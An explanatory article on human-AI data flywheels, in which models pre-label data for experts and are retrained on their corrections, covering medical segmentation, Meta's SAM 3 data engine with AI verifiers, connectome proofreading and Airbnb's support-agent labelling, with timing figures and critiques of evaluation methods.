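# Human-AI data flywheels: models that speed up expert labelling, and experts who check the models

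## The parts of a human-AI labelling loop

A human-AI data flywheel is a repeated cycle in which a model speeds up expert labelling, the model is retrained on the labels, and experts check the result. A label is the answer the model should learn to give for an item, such as the outline of a tumour on a scan or the grade of arthritis in a knee X-ray. Few people can supply such answers and their time is expensive, so in fields like medical imaging, labelling often delays the whole project. The loop is a way to get more labels from the same hours of expert time.

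The flywheel began as a metaphor for companies. Collins's *The Flywheel Effect* describes a 5,000-pound metal disk that gathers speed as people keep pushing it. Amazon adopted the idea after the 2001 dot-com bust, according to Collins's *Turning the Flywheel*. In machine learning, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) uses "data flywheel" for a pipeline that finds a driving model's errors, returns them to annotators for relabelling, and then retrains and redeploys the model.

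### A small loop, step by step

*CT–based AI score associates with perioperative outcomes in nephron–sparing surgery*, a study of kidney cancer, required outlines of kidneys and tumours on 450 CT scans. A senior radiologist and a senior urologist first outlined 50 scans by hand. The research team trained a first model on these seed labels, and the model drew rough outlines on the other 400 scans. Four junior radiologists corrected these proposed labels, a senior radiologist and a senior urologist reviewed the corrections, and the team used the results to improve the model. The team repeated this sequence several times. Each pass, from choosing the items to retraining and testing the model, is called a round.

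Loops vary widely in size. The clinic in *OsteoCAD* (2026) trained a bone-tumour model on 16 patients, had it propose outlines for 51 more, and retrained it on all 67 after experts had refined the proposals. Meta ran a far larger loop to build SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images.

Someone has to supply the seed labels, because the model learns from them what counts as a tumour. In *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, Makrehchi (2025) considers an alternative in which a computer tries every possible labelling of the unlabelled items, trains a model on each, and keeps the labelling whose model does best on a small trusted set. With two classes and *n* items there are 2ⁿ labellings, so fifty scans would require training about 10¹⁵ models. Experts would also still need to label the trusted set.

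The seed can also be written reports instead of finished outlines. In *Merlin Plus*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted masks (three-dimensional outlines) for tumours in nine organs that public models handled badly. Correcting a poor first model's output often takes as long as drawing from scratch, so they trained their first model on the scans' written radiology reports, which give the number, size and location of the tumours. Four radiologists then corrected around 450 of the model's masks in each of three rounds.

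The last part of the loop is testing the model, which requires blind labels. A blind label is one an expert gives before, or without, seeing any model output. A reference set is a set of items with blind labels that the team keeps out of training and uses to test the model. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* divided its patients into 14 for training and 8 for testing. A model drew the first outlines for the training patients, and radiologists corrected them. For the test patients, two expert radiologists drew everything from scratch and settled their differences by discussion.

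### Two flows that can interfere

The model helps the experts label faster, and the experts provide the judgement needed to train and check it. Bassi and colleagues had the same radiologist outline each of 20 randomly chosen scans twice, once by hand and once by correcting the model's mask. Correcting the mask cut the average time from 16 minutes to 3 for scans with only small tumours, and from 52 minutes to 18 for scans with larger tumours. The experts' corrections then become training data, and their labels show how often the model is wrong.

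An expert who has seen the model's answer is less able to judge whether it is right. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) asked two oncologists to outline the treatment target in 15 prostate patients by hand and, two months later, to edit outlines from a commercial program. Agreement between the two oncologists rose from 0.78 to 0.89 on the Dice score, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical outlines. But the edited outlines of the target were generally no more accurate than the hand-drawn ones when both were compared with a consensus outline from a panel of specialists. A plausible explanation is that both oncologists had moved towards the program, and so towards each other. With only two oncologists and one program, the study is weak evidence of how large this effect is, but it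 is enough to show that rising agreement can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

Experts who see a model's output while checking it can undercount its errors. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) had 10 experienced readers interpret 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with an AI system. Among the cancers that the system had missed, the median share the readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Accepting a model's wrong output when one would have got the case right unaided is called over-reliance. If a model missed 100 cancers and a team asked such readers to find the misses, they would find about 71 at the unaided rate and about 39 at the aided rate. The measured misses would fall by nearly half, although the model had not improved. The study deliberately used a test set with an unusually high share of AI errors, so the percentages may not carry over to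 ordinary screening.

A team also can't work out the model's accuracy from the log of corrections alone. If experts changed 40 of 400 proposed labels, the other 90% were not necessarily right. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of learning from corrections, explains that an error shows up in the log only if the expert sees the item, attends to the right part of it, notices the error and decides to mark it. The items in the log may also be a skewed sample. Bassi and colleagues, for example, sent their radiologists the masks that fitted the reports worst.

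Experts can see the model's proposal when they correct training labels, but they should label the reference set blind. At the timings Bassi and colleagues measured, outlining one small tumour blind takes as long as correcting five of the model's outlines, which makes it tempting to test on corrected labels instead.

A loop can go wrong in three main ways:

- Error compounding is the growth or persistence of errors because a model learns from labels that carry its own earlier mistakes.
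- Label drift is a change over time in what a label means to the people or models applying it.
- Circular evaluation is testing a model against labels that it, or a similar model, helped to produce.

### Self-training, active learning and pre-labelling

Several older methods share parts with the loop, and authors do not always keep the names apart.

Self-training has no expert in the loop. A model labels new items, the team keeps its most confident predictions (pseudo-labels), and the model trains on them as if they were true. Confident mistakes therefore become training data for the next model. Some systems called flywheels are close to self-training. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computer screens. Its developers began with data that people had partly annotated, and the model then became the main source of its own training data. In that system, tasks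 with checkable outcomes provide much of the quality control that experts provide in a human-AI data flywheel.

In active learning, the model picks the items whose labels would be most useful, often the ones it is least sure of, and the expert labels them from scratch. This reduces the number of labels a team needs but not the time each one takes. A loop can use active learning to choose its items, and Bassi and colleagues call their whole method active learning, although their radiologists start from the model's masks. In *hybrid labelling*, which Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024) teach in their *Hands-On Tutorial*, the model labels the simple items alone and people label the complex ones.

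In pre-labelling, a model proposes a label and an expert accepts or corrects it. Most loops include this step. When it is used alone, nobody retrains the model afterwards, so the experts' corrections improve only the items they correct. *AI generated annotations for Breast, Brain, Liver, Lungs, and Prostate cancer collections*, a project for the US National Cancer Institute's public scan collections, comes close to using pre-labelling alone. Its product was the annotations, and radiologists validated only about 10% of them because funding was limited.

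### Measuring the model and the experts

Suppose a reference set holds 200 scans, and experts labelling blind mark a tumour on 40 of them. The model flags 50 scans, and the counts are as follows.

| | Experts: tumour | Experts: no tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: tumour | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model: no tumour | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the model matches the experts, here (30 + 140) / 200, or 85%. A model that never flagged anything would still score 80%. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, here 30 / 50, or 60%. Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of real tumours that the model finds, here 30 / 40, or 75%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.67. The Dice score for outlines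 is the same formula with pixels in place of scans.

Two labellers will also sometimes agree by chance, especially when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the table, the model labels 25% of scans "tumour" and the experts label 20%, so two labellers guessing at those rates would agree on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65% of scans. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more labellers.

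Kappa matters most between the experts, because all the other figures are measured against the experts' labels. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade 50 knee X-rays on a five-grade scale of arthritis. Their gradings were within one grade of each other 84% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.181. Fifty-one high-school students had judged the same X-rays with and without a model's help, and the measured benefit depended on which labels were counted as correct. Help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when they were scored against labels from a public repository. When they were scored against the panel's consensus, on the 27 images it did not consider borderline, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain too small to tell from chance. The model had been trained on the same repository's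 labels, so it may have repeated their mistakes, and the repository's labels would have counted students who agreed with those mistakes as correct. The panel agreed so little that its consensus isn't clearly more reliable than the repository's labels, so the gain from the model's help remains uncertain.

Low agreement between experts also limits how high a model can score. In Bassi and colleagues' project, masks by two radiologists overlapped with an average Dice score of only 53%, compared with a reported median of 86% for pancreatic tumours. A model that scores 50% against one of those radiologists agrees with that radiologist about as well as the other one does.

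Precision can also look too low when the human labels have gaps, because some of the model's correct detections are counted as false alarms. In *Learning precise segmentation of neurofibrillary tangles from rapid manual point annotations*, an expert reviewed every apparent false alarm from a model that looks for tangles, a kind of protein clump, in brain tissue. The expert found 280 real tangles that a trainee had missed, which made the set of labelled tangles about 19% larger. The researchers then retrained the model on the fuller labels. This is the second flow at its most useful, but reviewing false alarms can't find tangles that both the trainee and the model missed.

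### Why the model is often a small one

A large language model is a general-purpose model that is trained on vast amounts of text and can attempt many tasks from written instructions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples from one task. Many loops use a specialised model, which a team has trained or fine-tuned for a single labelling or checking task, even where a general-purpose model could do it.

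*Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared small fine-tuned language models with a large prompted one on radiology reports. The task was to recognise phrases like "no evidence of dissection", so that a hospital's alert system doesn't react to the word "dissection" in them. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.957. Three small models, fine-tuned on 4,200 human-labelled reports, reached an F1 of 0.982 to 0.985. The large model, GPT-5.3 Chat, was given ten worked examples with its instructions and reached 0.974.

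That gap is small, and a newer general model could well close it. Cost is a more lasting reason to use a small model. GPT-5.3 Chat cost about 1.8 US cents per report, or about $22 for the 1,200 test reports, while the researchers ran a small model on a rented computer at 63 cents an hour. This cost recurs in every round of a loop, because the model goes through the unlabelled pool each time. A small model is also cheap to retrain, which matters because a loop retrains its model constantly.

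The case for using the general model is strongest at the start, when there are few expert labels to learn from. Weng and colleagues also trained small models on labels from large language models. Their F1 scores were about 0.04 lower than those of small models trained on human labels when the training set was small, and about 0.02 lower when it was large.

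## A complete loop in image segmentation, with timings

Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object in an image or short video. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe the "data engine", the loop that produced the model's training labels. They also timed annotators on the same items under four arrangements, so readers can see which parts of the loop saved time.

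The annotators worked on the task full time and had outlined objects in images before, but they were not specialists in the way radiologists are. They looked up concepts they didn't know, such as "kefir" or "pastille".

Meta had used similar loops for earlier models. SAM 1 (2023) outlines a single object after a click. Annotators who used it on video needed 37.8 seconds per frame, according to *SAM 2* (2024). An early version of SAM 2, which the team retrained twice during annotation, cut this to 7.4 seconds. The full model, which remembers earlier frames, cut it to 4.5 seconds.

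### From a phrase to a finished label

Each task in the SAM 3 engine consists of an image and a phrase, such as a picture of a fruit stall and the phrase "red apple".

1. A captioning model describes the image, and a language program extracts phrases like "red apple" from the description.
2. SAM 3 draws a mask for each object it identifies as a red apple.
3. In mask verification, an annotator accepts or rejects each mask. A mask fails if it covers the wrong object, has holes or leaves parts out.
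4. In exhaustivity verification, a different annotator decides whether the accepted masks cover every red apple in the image.
5. If an apple is missing, an annotator adds its mask, using SAM 1 to turn clicks into outlines.

Pairs that pass the exhaustivity check skip the correction step. If the stall has no red apples, the right answer is no masks, and the pair is finished once the checkers have removed any false masks and confirmed that no masks are missing. Annotators can also reject a phrase that nobody could outline, such as "it" or "blue".

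The object is absent in 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs in the main training set. Many of these pairs are hard negatives, where the current SAM 3 draws masks for the phrase anyway. For a photo of a grey Siamese cat, the engine might use "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua".

In a test with a shorter training run, increasing the hard negatives per image from 0 to 30 raised the model's main score, cgF1, from 28.3 to 43.0. This score is the product of two numbers, multiplied by 100. One is an F1 for the outlines, counted only on images that contain the object. The other is a correlation that measures how well the model decides whether the object is present, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Almost all of the gain came from better decisions about presence.

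### Four phases

Carion and colleagues ran the engine in four phases, and models took over more of the image work as it went on.

| Phase | Who checked the masks | Pairs added | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans | 4.3 million | First SAM 3 trained on these pairs |
| 2 | Humans and AI verifiers | 122 million | SAM 3 six times |
| 3 | Mostly AI verifiers | 19.5 million | SAM 3 seven times, AI verifiers three times |
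| 4 (video) | Humans | 134,000 video-phrase pairs | |

In phase 1, before SAM 3 existed, an off-the-shelf object detector found the objects and SAM 2 drew the masks. Humans checked 4.3 million pairs, and these seed labels trained the first SAM 3, which then took over drawing the masks. The annotators' accept and reject decisions trained the first AI verifiers.

In phase 3 the team moved to rarer concepts and new kinds of image, 15 in all. In phase 4 it turned to video and focused human effort on the clips where SAM 3 was most likely to fail, such as crowded scenes.

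SAM 3's score on the project's main benchmark rose from 21.4 after phase 2 to 54.4 after phase 3. We can't attribute the whole increase to the 19.5 million pairs from phase 3, because the team also added public datasets and 1.7 billion pairs that models had labelled without humans.

A separate experiment with a lighter version of the model isolates the effect of the main training set. Without it, the model scored 23.7. A random 1% of the set, about 1.5 million pairs, raised the score to 34.0. With 20% the score was 42.2, and the remaining 80% added only 3.3 points, bringing it to 45.5. The random 1% already included hard cases found in later rounds of labelling, so its score doesn't show that the team could have stopped after labelling the first 1%.

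### AI verifiers

An AI verifier is a model trained to accept or reject a proposed label in place of a human checker. Carion and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each check by fine-tuning Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input.

Both verifiers answer a multiple-choice question. For mask verification, the model receives a shortened version of the annotators' guidelines and two views of the image, one zoomed out with a box around the object and one zoomed in with the mask highlighted. It chooses one of five answers. For exhaustivity verification, it receives the image with boxes around all the accepted objects and chooses one of six answers.

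The correction step also supplied training examples, since a hand-drawn mask is an example of a good mask and a pair that an annotator has completed is an example of a full set. The team first trained a shared model on more than 200 million examples from both tasks, then fine-tuned the two verifiers on roughly 10 million high-quality human decisions. Both totals are well above the 4.3 million pairs of phase 1. One pair can yield several examples because annotators judge each mask separately, but the totals probably also include labels from later phases.

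To compare the verifiers with people, the researchers took items that several annotators had checked. They set aside one annotator's answer, treated the others' majority answer as correct, and scored both the AI verifier and that annotator against it.

| | Human checker | AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Is each mask good? | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Are all instances marked? | 81.8% | 81.1% |

The AI verifier scored higher on mask quality in all seven kinds of image tested. It scored lower on exhaustivity in five of the seven, though never by more than about three percentage points.

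These figures support using the verifiers in place of a single annotator, but they don't show that the verifiers detect problems that people miss. A single annotator disagreed with the majority on mask quality about a quarter of the time, and a model trained on millions of decisions can average out these individual differences. If most annotators share a mistake, the verifier will probably learn it, and this test will count it as correct.

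The verifiers catch errors that SAM 3 makes by itself. When the researchers used them to filter SAM 3's output on the benchmark, the score rose from 54.0 to 62.3, closing nearly half the gap to the human score of 72.8. A verifier can be more reliable than the model it checks because judging a finished mask is easier than finding and drawing every object. The same advantage let the researchers improve SAM 3 on food images without any human labels of those images.

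In a new subject area, the mask verifier usually matched humans without further training. The exhaustivity verifier usually started worse than humans and needed a few thousand examples from that area to catch up. A likely reason is that a ragged outline looks much the same on any object, but checking whether every pastille has been marked requires recognizing pastilles.

### Three annotators for each benchmark item

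In SA-Co/Gold, the most carefully labelled part of the benchmark, three annotators labelled each image-phrase pair, and the team kept all three versions. People can reasonably disagree about what a phrase covers. A mask for "person", for example, may or may not include the backpack someone is wearing. The team therefore compares a model's answer with all three versions and counts only the best match.

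The human score of 72.8 is also generous, because for each item it uses the two of the three annotators who agreed best. On the items with three sets of labels, the best-matching pairs scored 76.2, while randomly chosen pairs scored 55.5. SAM 3's score of about 54 is well below the human score when both use the best match, but only slightly below the score for two randomly chosen annotators.

The hard negatives are an exception to the three-annotator rule because there were so many of them. The team collected only one label for each, then had people relabel about a thousand pairs in each subject area to estimate human accuracy.

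Carion and colleagues give two accounts of how the three annotators worked. In their discussion of human performance, they write that the annotators drew every mask from scratch with SAM 1, without seeing any output from SAM 3. In the description of the dataset at the end of the paper, they write that the annotators reviewed masks proposed by SAM 3. In this account, a mask was included only if all three annotators accepted it, and pairs with missing objects went on to manual annotation. If the second account is correct, the benchmark would favour SAM 3 over rival models, and the human score would be too high because three people who start from the same masks tend to agree.

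### Where the time went

For the timing experiment, annotators labelled the same image-phrase pairs in four ways. The phrases named specific foods and drinks, a subject on which neither SAM 3 nor the AI verifiers had trained. In the first method, an annotator received only the image and the phrase. In the second, the annotator also received SAM 3's masks. In the third, humans did mask verification, exhaustivity verification and correction as separate steps. In the fourth, AI verifiers did both checks and humans did only the corrections.

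The table below gives the average human time per pair, in seconds. The last row is a recalculation for a set in which half the objects are present.

| | Phrase only | Masks supplied | Separate steps, all human | Separate steps, AI verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 236 | 205 | 207 | 152 |
| Object absent | 71 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| Average, 88.5% absent | 90 | 86 | 50 | 23 |
| Average, 50% absent | 153.5 | 137.5 | 118.5 | 79 |

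The 23 seconds in the third row is a weighted average of the two figures above it:

0.885 × 6 + 0.115 × 152 = 5.3 + 17.5 = 22.8

Human time fell by 67 seconds, from 90 to 23. Of that reduction, 4 seconds came from supplying masks, 36 from splitting the work into steps, and 27 from the AI verifiers.

Supplying masks is the part that most resembles ordinary pre-labelling, and it saved less than 5%. Even where the object was present, it saved only 13%. By contrast, Bassi and colleagues' radiologist worked about three to five times as fast when correcting a model's masks. The results probably differ because drawing took most of the radiologist's time but only a small part of the annotators'. The annotators probably had SAM 1 to turn clicks into outlines even when they started from nothing, as they did for the benchmark. Even with a proposed mask, they still had to work out what the phrase meant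 and search the image for it.

Splitting the work saved time only where the object was absent. The time fell from 70 seconds to 30 in those cases, but rose from 205 to 207 seconds where the object was present. An annotator who only has to confirm that nothing is missing can answer one question and move on without opening a drawing task.

The AI verifiers sped up work on both kinds of pair, but much more for absent objects than for present ones. For absent objects they cut the time from 30 seconds to 6, a fivefold speed-up. For present objects they cut it from 207 seconds to 152, so annotators finished about 36% more pairs per hour. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), an update of the company's original announcement, uses these two ratios as its headline figures. Both compare the full engine with human annotators who already work in separate steps. Compared with an annotator who has only the phrase,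 the full engine is about 12 times as fast for absent objects and 1.6 times as fast for present ones.

### The speed-up depends on the mix

Because the two ratios are so far apart, the overall speed-up depends mainly on the share of objects that are absent. If *a* is that share, the average time per pair is 6*a* + 152(1 − *a*) with AI verifiers and 30*a* + 207(1 − *a*) with human checkers. At SAM 3's share of 88.5%, the verifiers make the work 2.2 times as fast. With an even mix, the averages are 79 and 118.5 seconds, so the work is only 1.5 times as fast. The verifiers double the speed only if more than about 84% of the objects are absent.

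The engine also partly shaped SAM 3's mix. Its developers were able to generate hard negatives in bulk because a pair with an absent object took only 6 seconds of human time. A team that had to spend 71 seconds on each would probably have used fewer. The comparison of 90 seconds with 23 is therefore a fair measure of producing this dataset, but it overstates the time the engine would save a team that mostly needs outlines of objects that are present.

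Every scan in the kidney cancer project described earlier contained something to outline, so the "object present" row is the better guide to how much time AI verifiers might save in a project like that. A hospital searching thousands of mostly healthy scans for rare tumours would have a mix closer to SAM 3's. Any team can make the same calculation in advance by timing a few dozen items of each kind and weighting the average times by the share of each kind it expects.

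### Video took longer

Carion and colleagues ran a smaller timing experiment on video, using only phrases whose objects were present. Annotators who started from the phrase alone took 2,307 seconds (about 38 minutes) per video-phrase pair. Those who checked and corrected the model's proposals took 3,221 seconds (about 54 minutes), 40% longer, but marked 9% more objects (1,860 compared with 1,700).

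The proposals raised the time per object from about 15 minutes to about 19, and each additional object took about an hour of extra work. The extra time could still be worthwhile, because the researchers think the proposals drew annotators' attention to places they would otherwise have overlooked, and overlooked objects would be missing from the training labels. The slower method might therefore suit a team that needs complete labels better than one that needs many labelled videos. The experiment took place before the final clean-up of the data, which may have removed some of the additional objects.

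The video experiment had no AI verifiers and no absent objects, the two things that saved the most time on images. The 54 minutes were human time, so a faster model wouldn't have changed the result much. Meta released one in March 2026, SAM 3.1, which processes video with a moderate number of objects at 32 frames per second instead of 16.

### What the timings leave out

The timing experiment measured speed but not the quality of the finished labels. Carion and colleagues argue that quality was similar in all four arrangements because the AI verifiers are about as accurate as human ones. That argument is reasonable but indirect. On food and drink, the AI verifier scored 79.4% for mask quality, compared with 76.8% for humans, and 75.1% for exhaustivity, compared with 76.7%. The slightly lower exhaustivity score matters most, because a pair that wrongly passes that check never reaches a human.

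The timings also leave out the work of managing the annotators. Each annotator had two days of training and then a trial period before joining the project. Their employer's quality team reviewed about 10% of their output on average, and the researchers met with the employer every week to discuss common mistakes and update the guidelines. All four arrangements would need some of this work, so leaving it out affects the estimate of total labour more than the comparison between them.

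Only the arrangements that use the models require the work of building them. Training the released version of SAM 3 took 172,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s and 86,000 on the faster H200s. The team had also retrained earlier versions 13 times in phases 2 and 3, trained the verifiers, and run all of these models over millions of images.

The seed labels also took human work. At 50 seconds each, checking the 4.3 million pairs of phase 1 would have taken about 60,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person. This is only a rough guide, because the timings come from a harder subject with a different mix of phrases. If the verifiers then save 27 seconds per pair, it takes about 8 million more pairs to save that many hours. SAM 3's engine went on to add more than 140 million, and the seed labels also trained SAM 3 itself. A clinic with 400 scans could never save enough time to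 make up for that much checking. It would have to start from an existing model and fine-tune a verifier on the few hundred or few thousand decisions its experts can supply.

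## Time saved in medicine, biology and customer support

### Lesions and heart chambers

For *MedSAM2*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's SAM 2 model on public medical datasets. They then ran three loops with the fine-tuned model, on lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) in CT scans, liver lesions in MRI scans, and heart chambers in ultrasound videos.

The dataset already included a box around each CT lesion, drawn on the lesion's middle slice. MedSAM2 outlined the lesion on that slice, and a radiology student corrected the outline and marked the lesion's top and bottom slices. The model then extended the outline through the slices in between, and the student corrected the result. A senior radiologist checked and revised every finished outline. The team retrained the model after the first and second rounds.

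The table gives average human time in seconds, with the number of items in brackets. The last column is a recalculation that weights each round by its number of items.

| | By hand | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT lesion | 525.9 | 289.2 (500) | 185.3 (1,500) | 74.3 (3,000) | 129 |
| MRI liver lesion | 520.3 | 240.5 (498) | 150.7 (996) | 65.2 (2,490) | 108 |
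| Ultrasound frame | 102.3 | 65.7 (44,165) | 23.1 (72,794) | 8.4 (134,591) | 23 |

Ma and colleagues' headline figure is a time saving of more than 85%, but that applies only to the third round. Over all three rounds, the saving was 75% for CT, 79% for MRI and 78% for ultrasound. They also write that labelling the 3,984 liver lesions took about as long as labelling 500 by hand would have, but the number calculated from their own timings is about 830.

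The manual labelling times are the weakest part of the comparison. They come from a senior radiologist who outlined five CT lesions, five MRI lesions and ten ultrasound frames, whereas students did the model-assisted labelling. Lesions vary a lot in size, so timing five of them gives only a rough average.

The time a model saves also depends on who is annotating. Dong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, had five people outline lung nodules both by hand and by clicking to guide SAM 1. A medical student and three people with no medical training were about 30% faster with the model, but a radiologist with 12 years of experience was slightly slower. The researchers suggest that the radiologist was already close to top speed by hand and had to get used to a new way of working. We therefore can't work out how much time the model would save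 either a radiologist or a student by comparing the radiologist's unaided time with the student's aided time.

Retraining is only one possible reason the times fell from round to round. The students were also getting more practice, and in the MRI project they started with the hardest scans. Each lesion appeared on eight scans, and the team first chose those where two versions of the model's outline disagreed most. By the third round the students were working on the easier scans, and had probably outlined the same lesion three times already. This order can't fully explain the drop, though, because the CT times fell just as steeply and Ma and colleagues describe no such ordering there.

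Nobody checked the finished labels against a sample of lesions outlined without seeing the model's outlines. The senior radiologist's review was a safeguard, but it covered outlines that the model had started.

### An estimated saving for pancreatic tumours

*ScaleMAI* (Li, Bassi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that labelled pancreatic tumours and 88 anatomical structures in 47,315 CT scans. Models compared labels and replaced many of the faulty ones, and experts handled less than 5% of the refinement.

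A radiologist needs 4 to 5 minutes to outline a tumour that the model missed, but less than 5 seconds to delete a false alarm, so one missed tumour takes as long to fix as about 50 false alarms. Li and colleagues therefore set the model to flag anything remotely suspicious, which gave it a recall of 99% with 0.6 false alarms per scan. If a patient's radiology report mentioned no tumour, software could delete the false alarms without a radiologist.

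The claim that the method cuts annotation time "by up to 92%" is based on the same two times. Li and colleagues describe no experiment in which radiologists labelled the same scans with and without the method. Neither time covers tumours that the model found but outlined badly, and correcting those outlines could take up much of a radiologist's day.

An estimate of time saved also depends heavily on how long the work is assumed to take by hand. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) describes AbdomenAtlas 1.1, another large CT collection, in which four senior radiologists corrected a model's outlines between rounds of retraining. The paper estimates that outlining by hand takes 30 to 60 minutes per organ, so almost any correction step looks fast by comparison.

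Some indirect evidence suggests that the ScaleMAI labels are good. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of model separately on their dataset and three others, then tested each model on 300 hand-labelled scans. The model trained on ScaleMAI's labels did best on all nine organs. But the ScaleMAI dataset was also much larger than the others, which could explain the result even if its individual labels are no better.

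### Proofreading maps of the brain

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers photograph thin layers of brain tissue with an electron microscope, and software traces each neuron through the stack of images. The software sometimes mistakenly joins two neurons or breaks one into fragments, so trained proofreaders correct its output.

Tracing by hand took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron in early projects, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In *Eyewire II*, a map of the mouse retina, the median time to proofread a cell ranged from 2 minutes for bipolar cells, which needed few or no corrections, to about 40 minutes for the types with the most errors. The gap is so wide that software must account for much of it, but the figures come from different tissue and imaging methods, so their ratio isn't a reliable measure of the speed-up.

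Proofreading the connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system took 29 experts three years and about 44 person-years of work, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) used decisions from that project to train a model that takes over some of the proofreading.

In the task they started with, a proofreader looks at two fragments and decides whether they belong to the same neuron. The team trained the model on 40,000 of these decisions and tested it on another 20,000, of which about 20% were real matches. At one setting, the model had a precision and a recall of 90%. On 20,000 pairs with 4,000 real matches, this works out as follows:

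1. The model flags 4,000 pairs, of which 3,600 are real matches.
2. Proofreaders review those 4,000 pairs, a fifth of the original queue, and reject the 400 false alarms.
3. The other 400 real matches stay in the part of the queue that nobody reviews.

Proofreaders would then find 90% of the matches with 20% of the work. The paper's conclusion mistakenly describes this as a 20% reduction in time. The calculation assumes that every pair takes equally long to judge, but the flagged pairs might take longer, since real matches and convincing false alarms are probably harder to judge than obvious mismatches.

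Huang and colleagues then ran a version of the model on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined, and automatically attached 200,000 of them to neurons. To estimate the error rate, proofreaders checked a random sample of 2,000 proposed attachments. The team chose a cut-off with an expected error rate below 3%, or fewer than 6,000 wrong attachments. The proofreaders could see what the model had proposed, so the check was not blind, and they sometimes disagreed with each other.

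The researchers estimate that this work would have taken proofreaders about 4 person-years, at around 200 fragments a day each, or about a tenth of the 44 person-years the project took. But nobody would have examined those fragments otherwise, so the model made the map more complete and didn't shorten the project. The share of connections with an identified neuron at both ends rose by 1.3 percentage points.

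Some claimed savings are projections for maps that don't exist yet. Google Research reports that training on artificial neuron shapes reduced tracing errors by 4.4%, and calculates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a map of a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to errors, the full job would take about 3,600 person-years. The projected saving depends on that total, which is much less certain than the measured 4.4% reduction.

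### Support agents who label while they work

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that saved a different kind of time at Airbnb, where a language model suggests replies for customer support agents to use. When a customer writes in, one model searches a collection of policies, guides and past cases, a second ranks the results, and a third uses the best ones to write the suggestions.

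Airbnb used to improve these models with labels that people added to stored and simulated conversations. Updating the models this way took three months. In the new system, 40 agents labelled more than 5,000 live cases during their normal work, each labelling about 11 a day. They worked in a messaging channel where customers could wait hours for a reply.

The agents made four kinds of annotation:

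- **Preference:** which of two suggested replies is better, and by how much.
- **Adoption:** whether the agent used the suggestion, and why.
- **Relevance:** whether the documents behind the suggestion were relevant to the case.
- **Missing knowledge:** what information the agent needed that the system hadn't found.

The relevance and missing-knowledge labels train the search and ranking models, while the preference and adoption labels train the model that writes the replies. Training this model on clear preferences alone made its replies more helpful but their citations less accurate. When the team kept only preferred replies that agents had also adopted, helpfulness and citation accuracy both improved over the existing model.

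A language model and human reviewers compared the annotations with what the agent told the customer. For example, if an agent marked a policy as irrelevant and then quoted it, the annotation was probably wrong. Filtering removed 14% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 35% of those for the reply model.

The new system cut the time between updates from months to weeks. At 11 cases a day each, 40 agents can label 5,000 cases in under 12 working days, so the speed came partly from dividing the labelling among people who were already handling the cases.

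There is no evidence that each label took less time. The median time for each kind of annotation was between 1 and 2 minutes, but a few cases took far longer, and the averages add up to almost 16 minutes per case, or nearly three hours for 11 cases a day. These averages may include time when an agent had a case open but was doing something else. Zhao and colleagues report that the agents who labelled stayed about as productive as those who didn't, but they give no figures.

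The researchers measured the effect on the models by comparing the existing system with versions retrained on the old kind of labels and on live labels.

| | Existing models | Retrained on offline labels | Retrained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
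| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents agents cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The paper's main results, such as an 11.7% gain in finding relevant documents and an 8.4% gain in helpfulness, are differences between the first and last columns. Much of the improvement came from retraining on new labels of any kind. The offline labels alone produced 40% to 70% of the gain, depending on the measure.

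Even the remaining gain may not be due to live labelling. The test cases were the most recent tenth of the live-labelled data, so their labels came from the same agents and tool as the live training labels, which gives the models trained on live labels an advantage. The agents had also seen the system's suggestions, so the test labels weren't blind.

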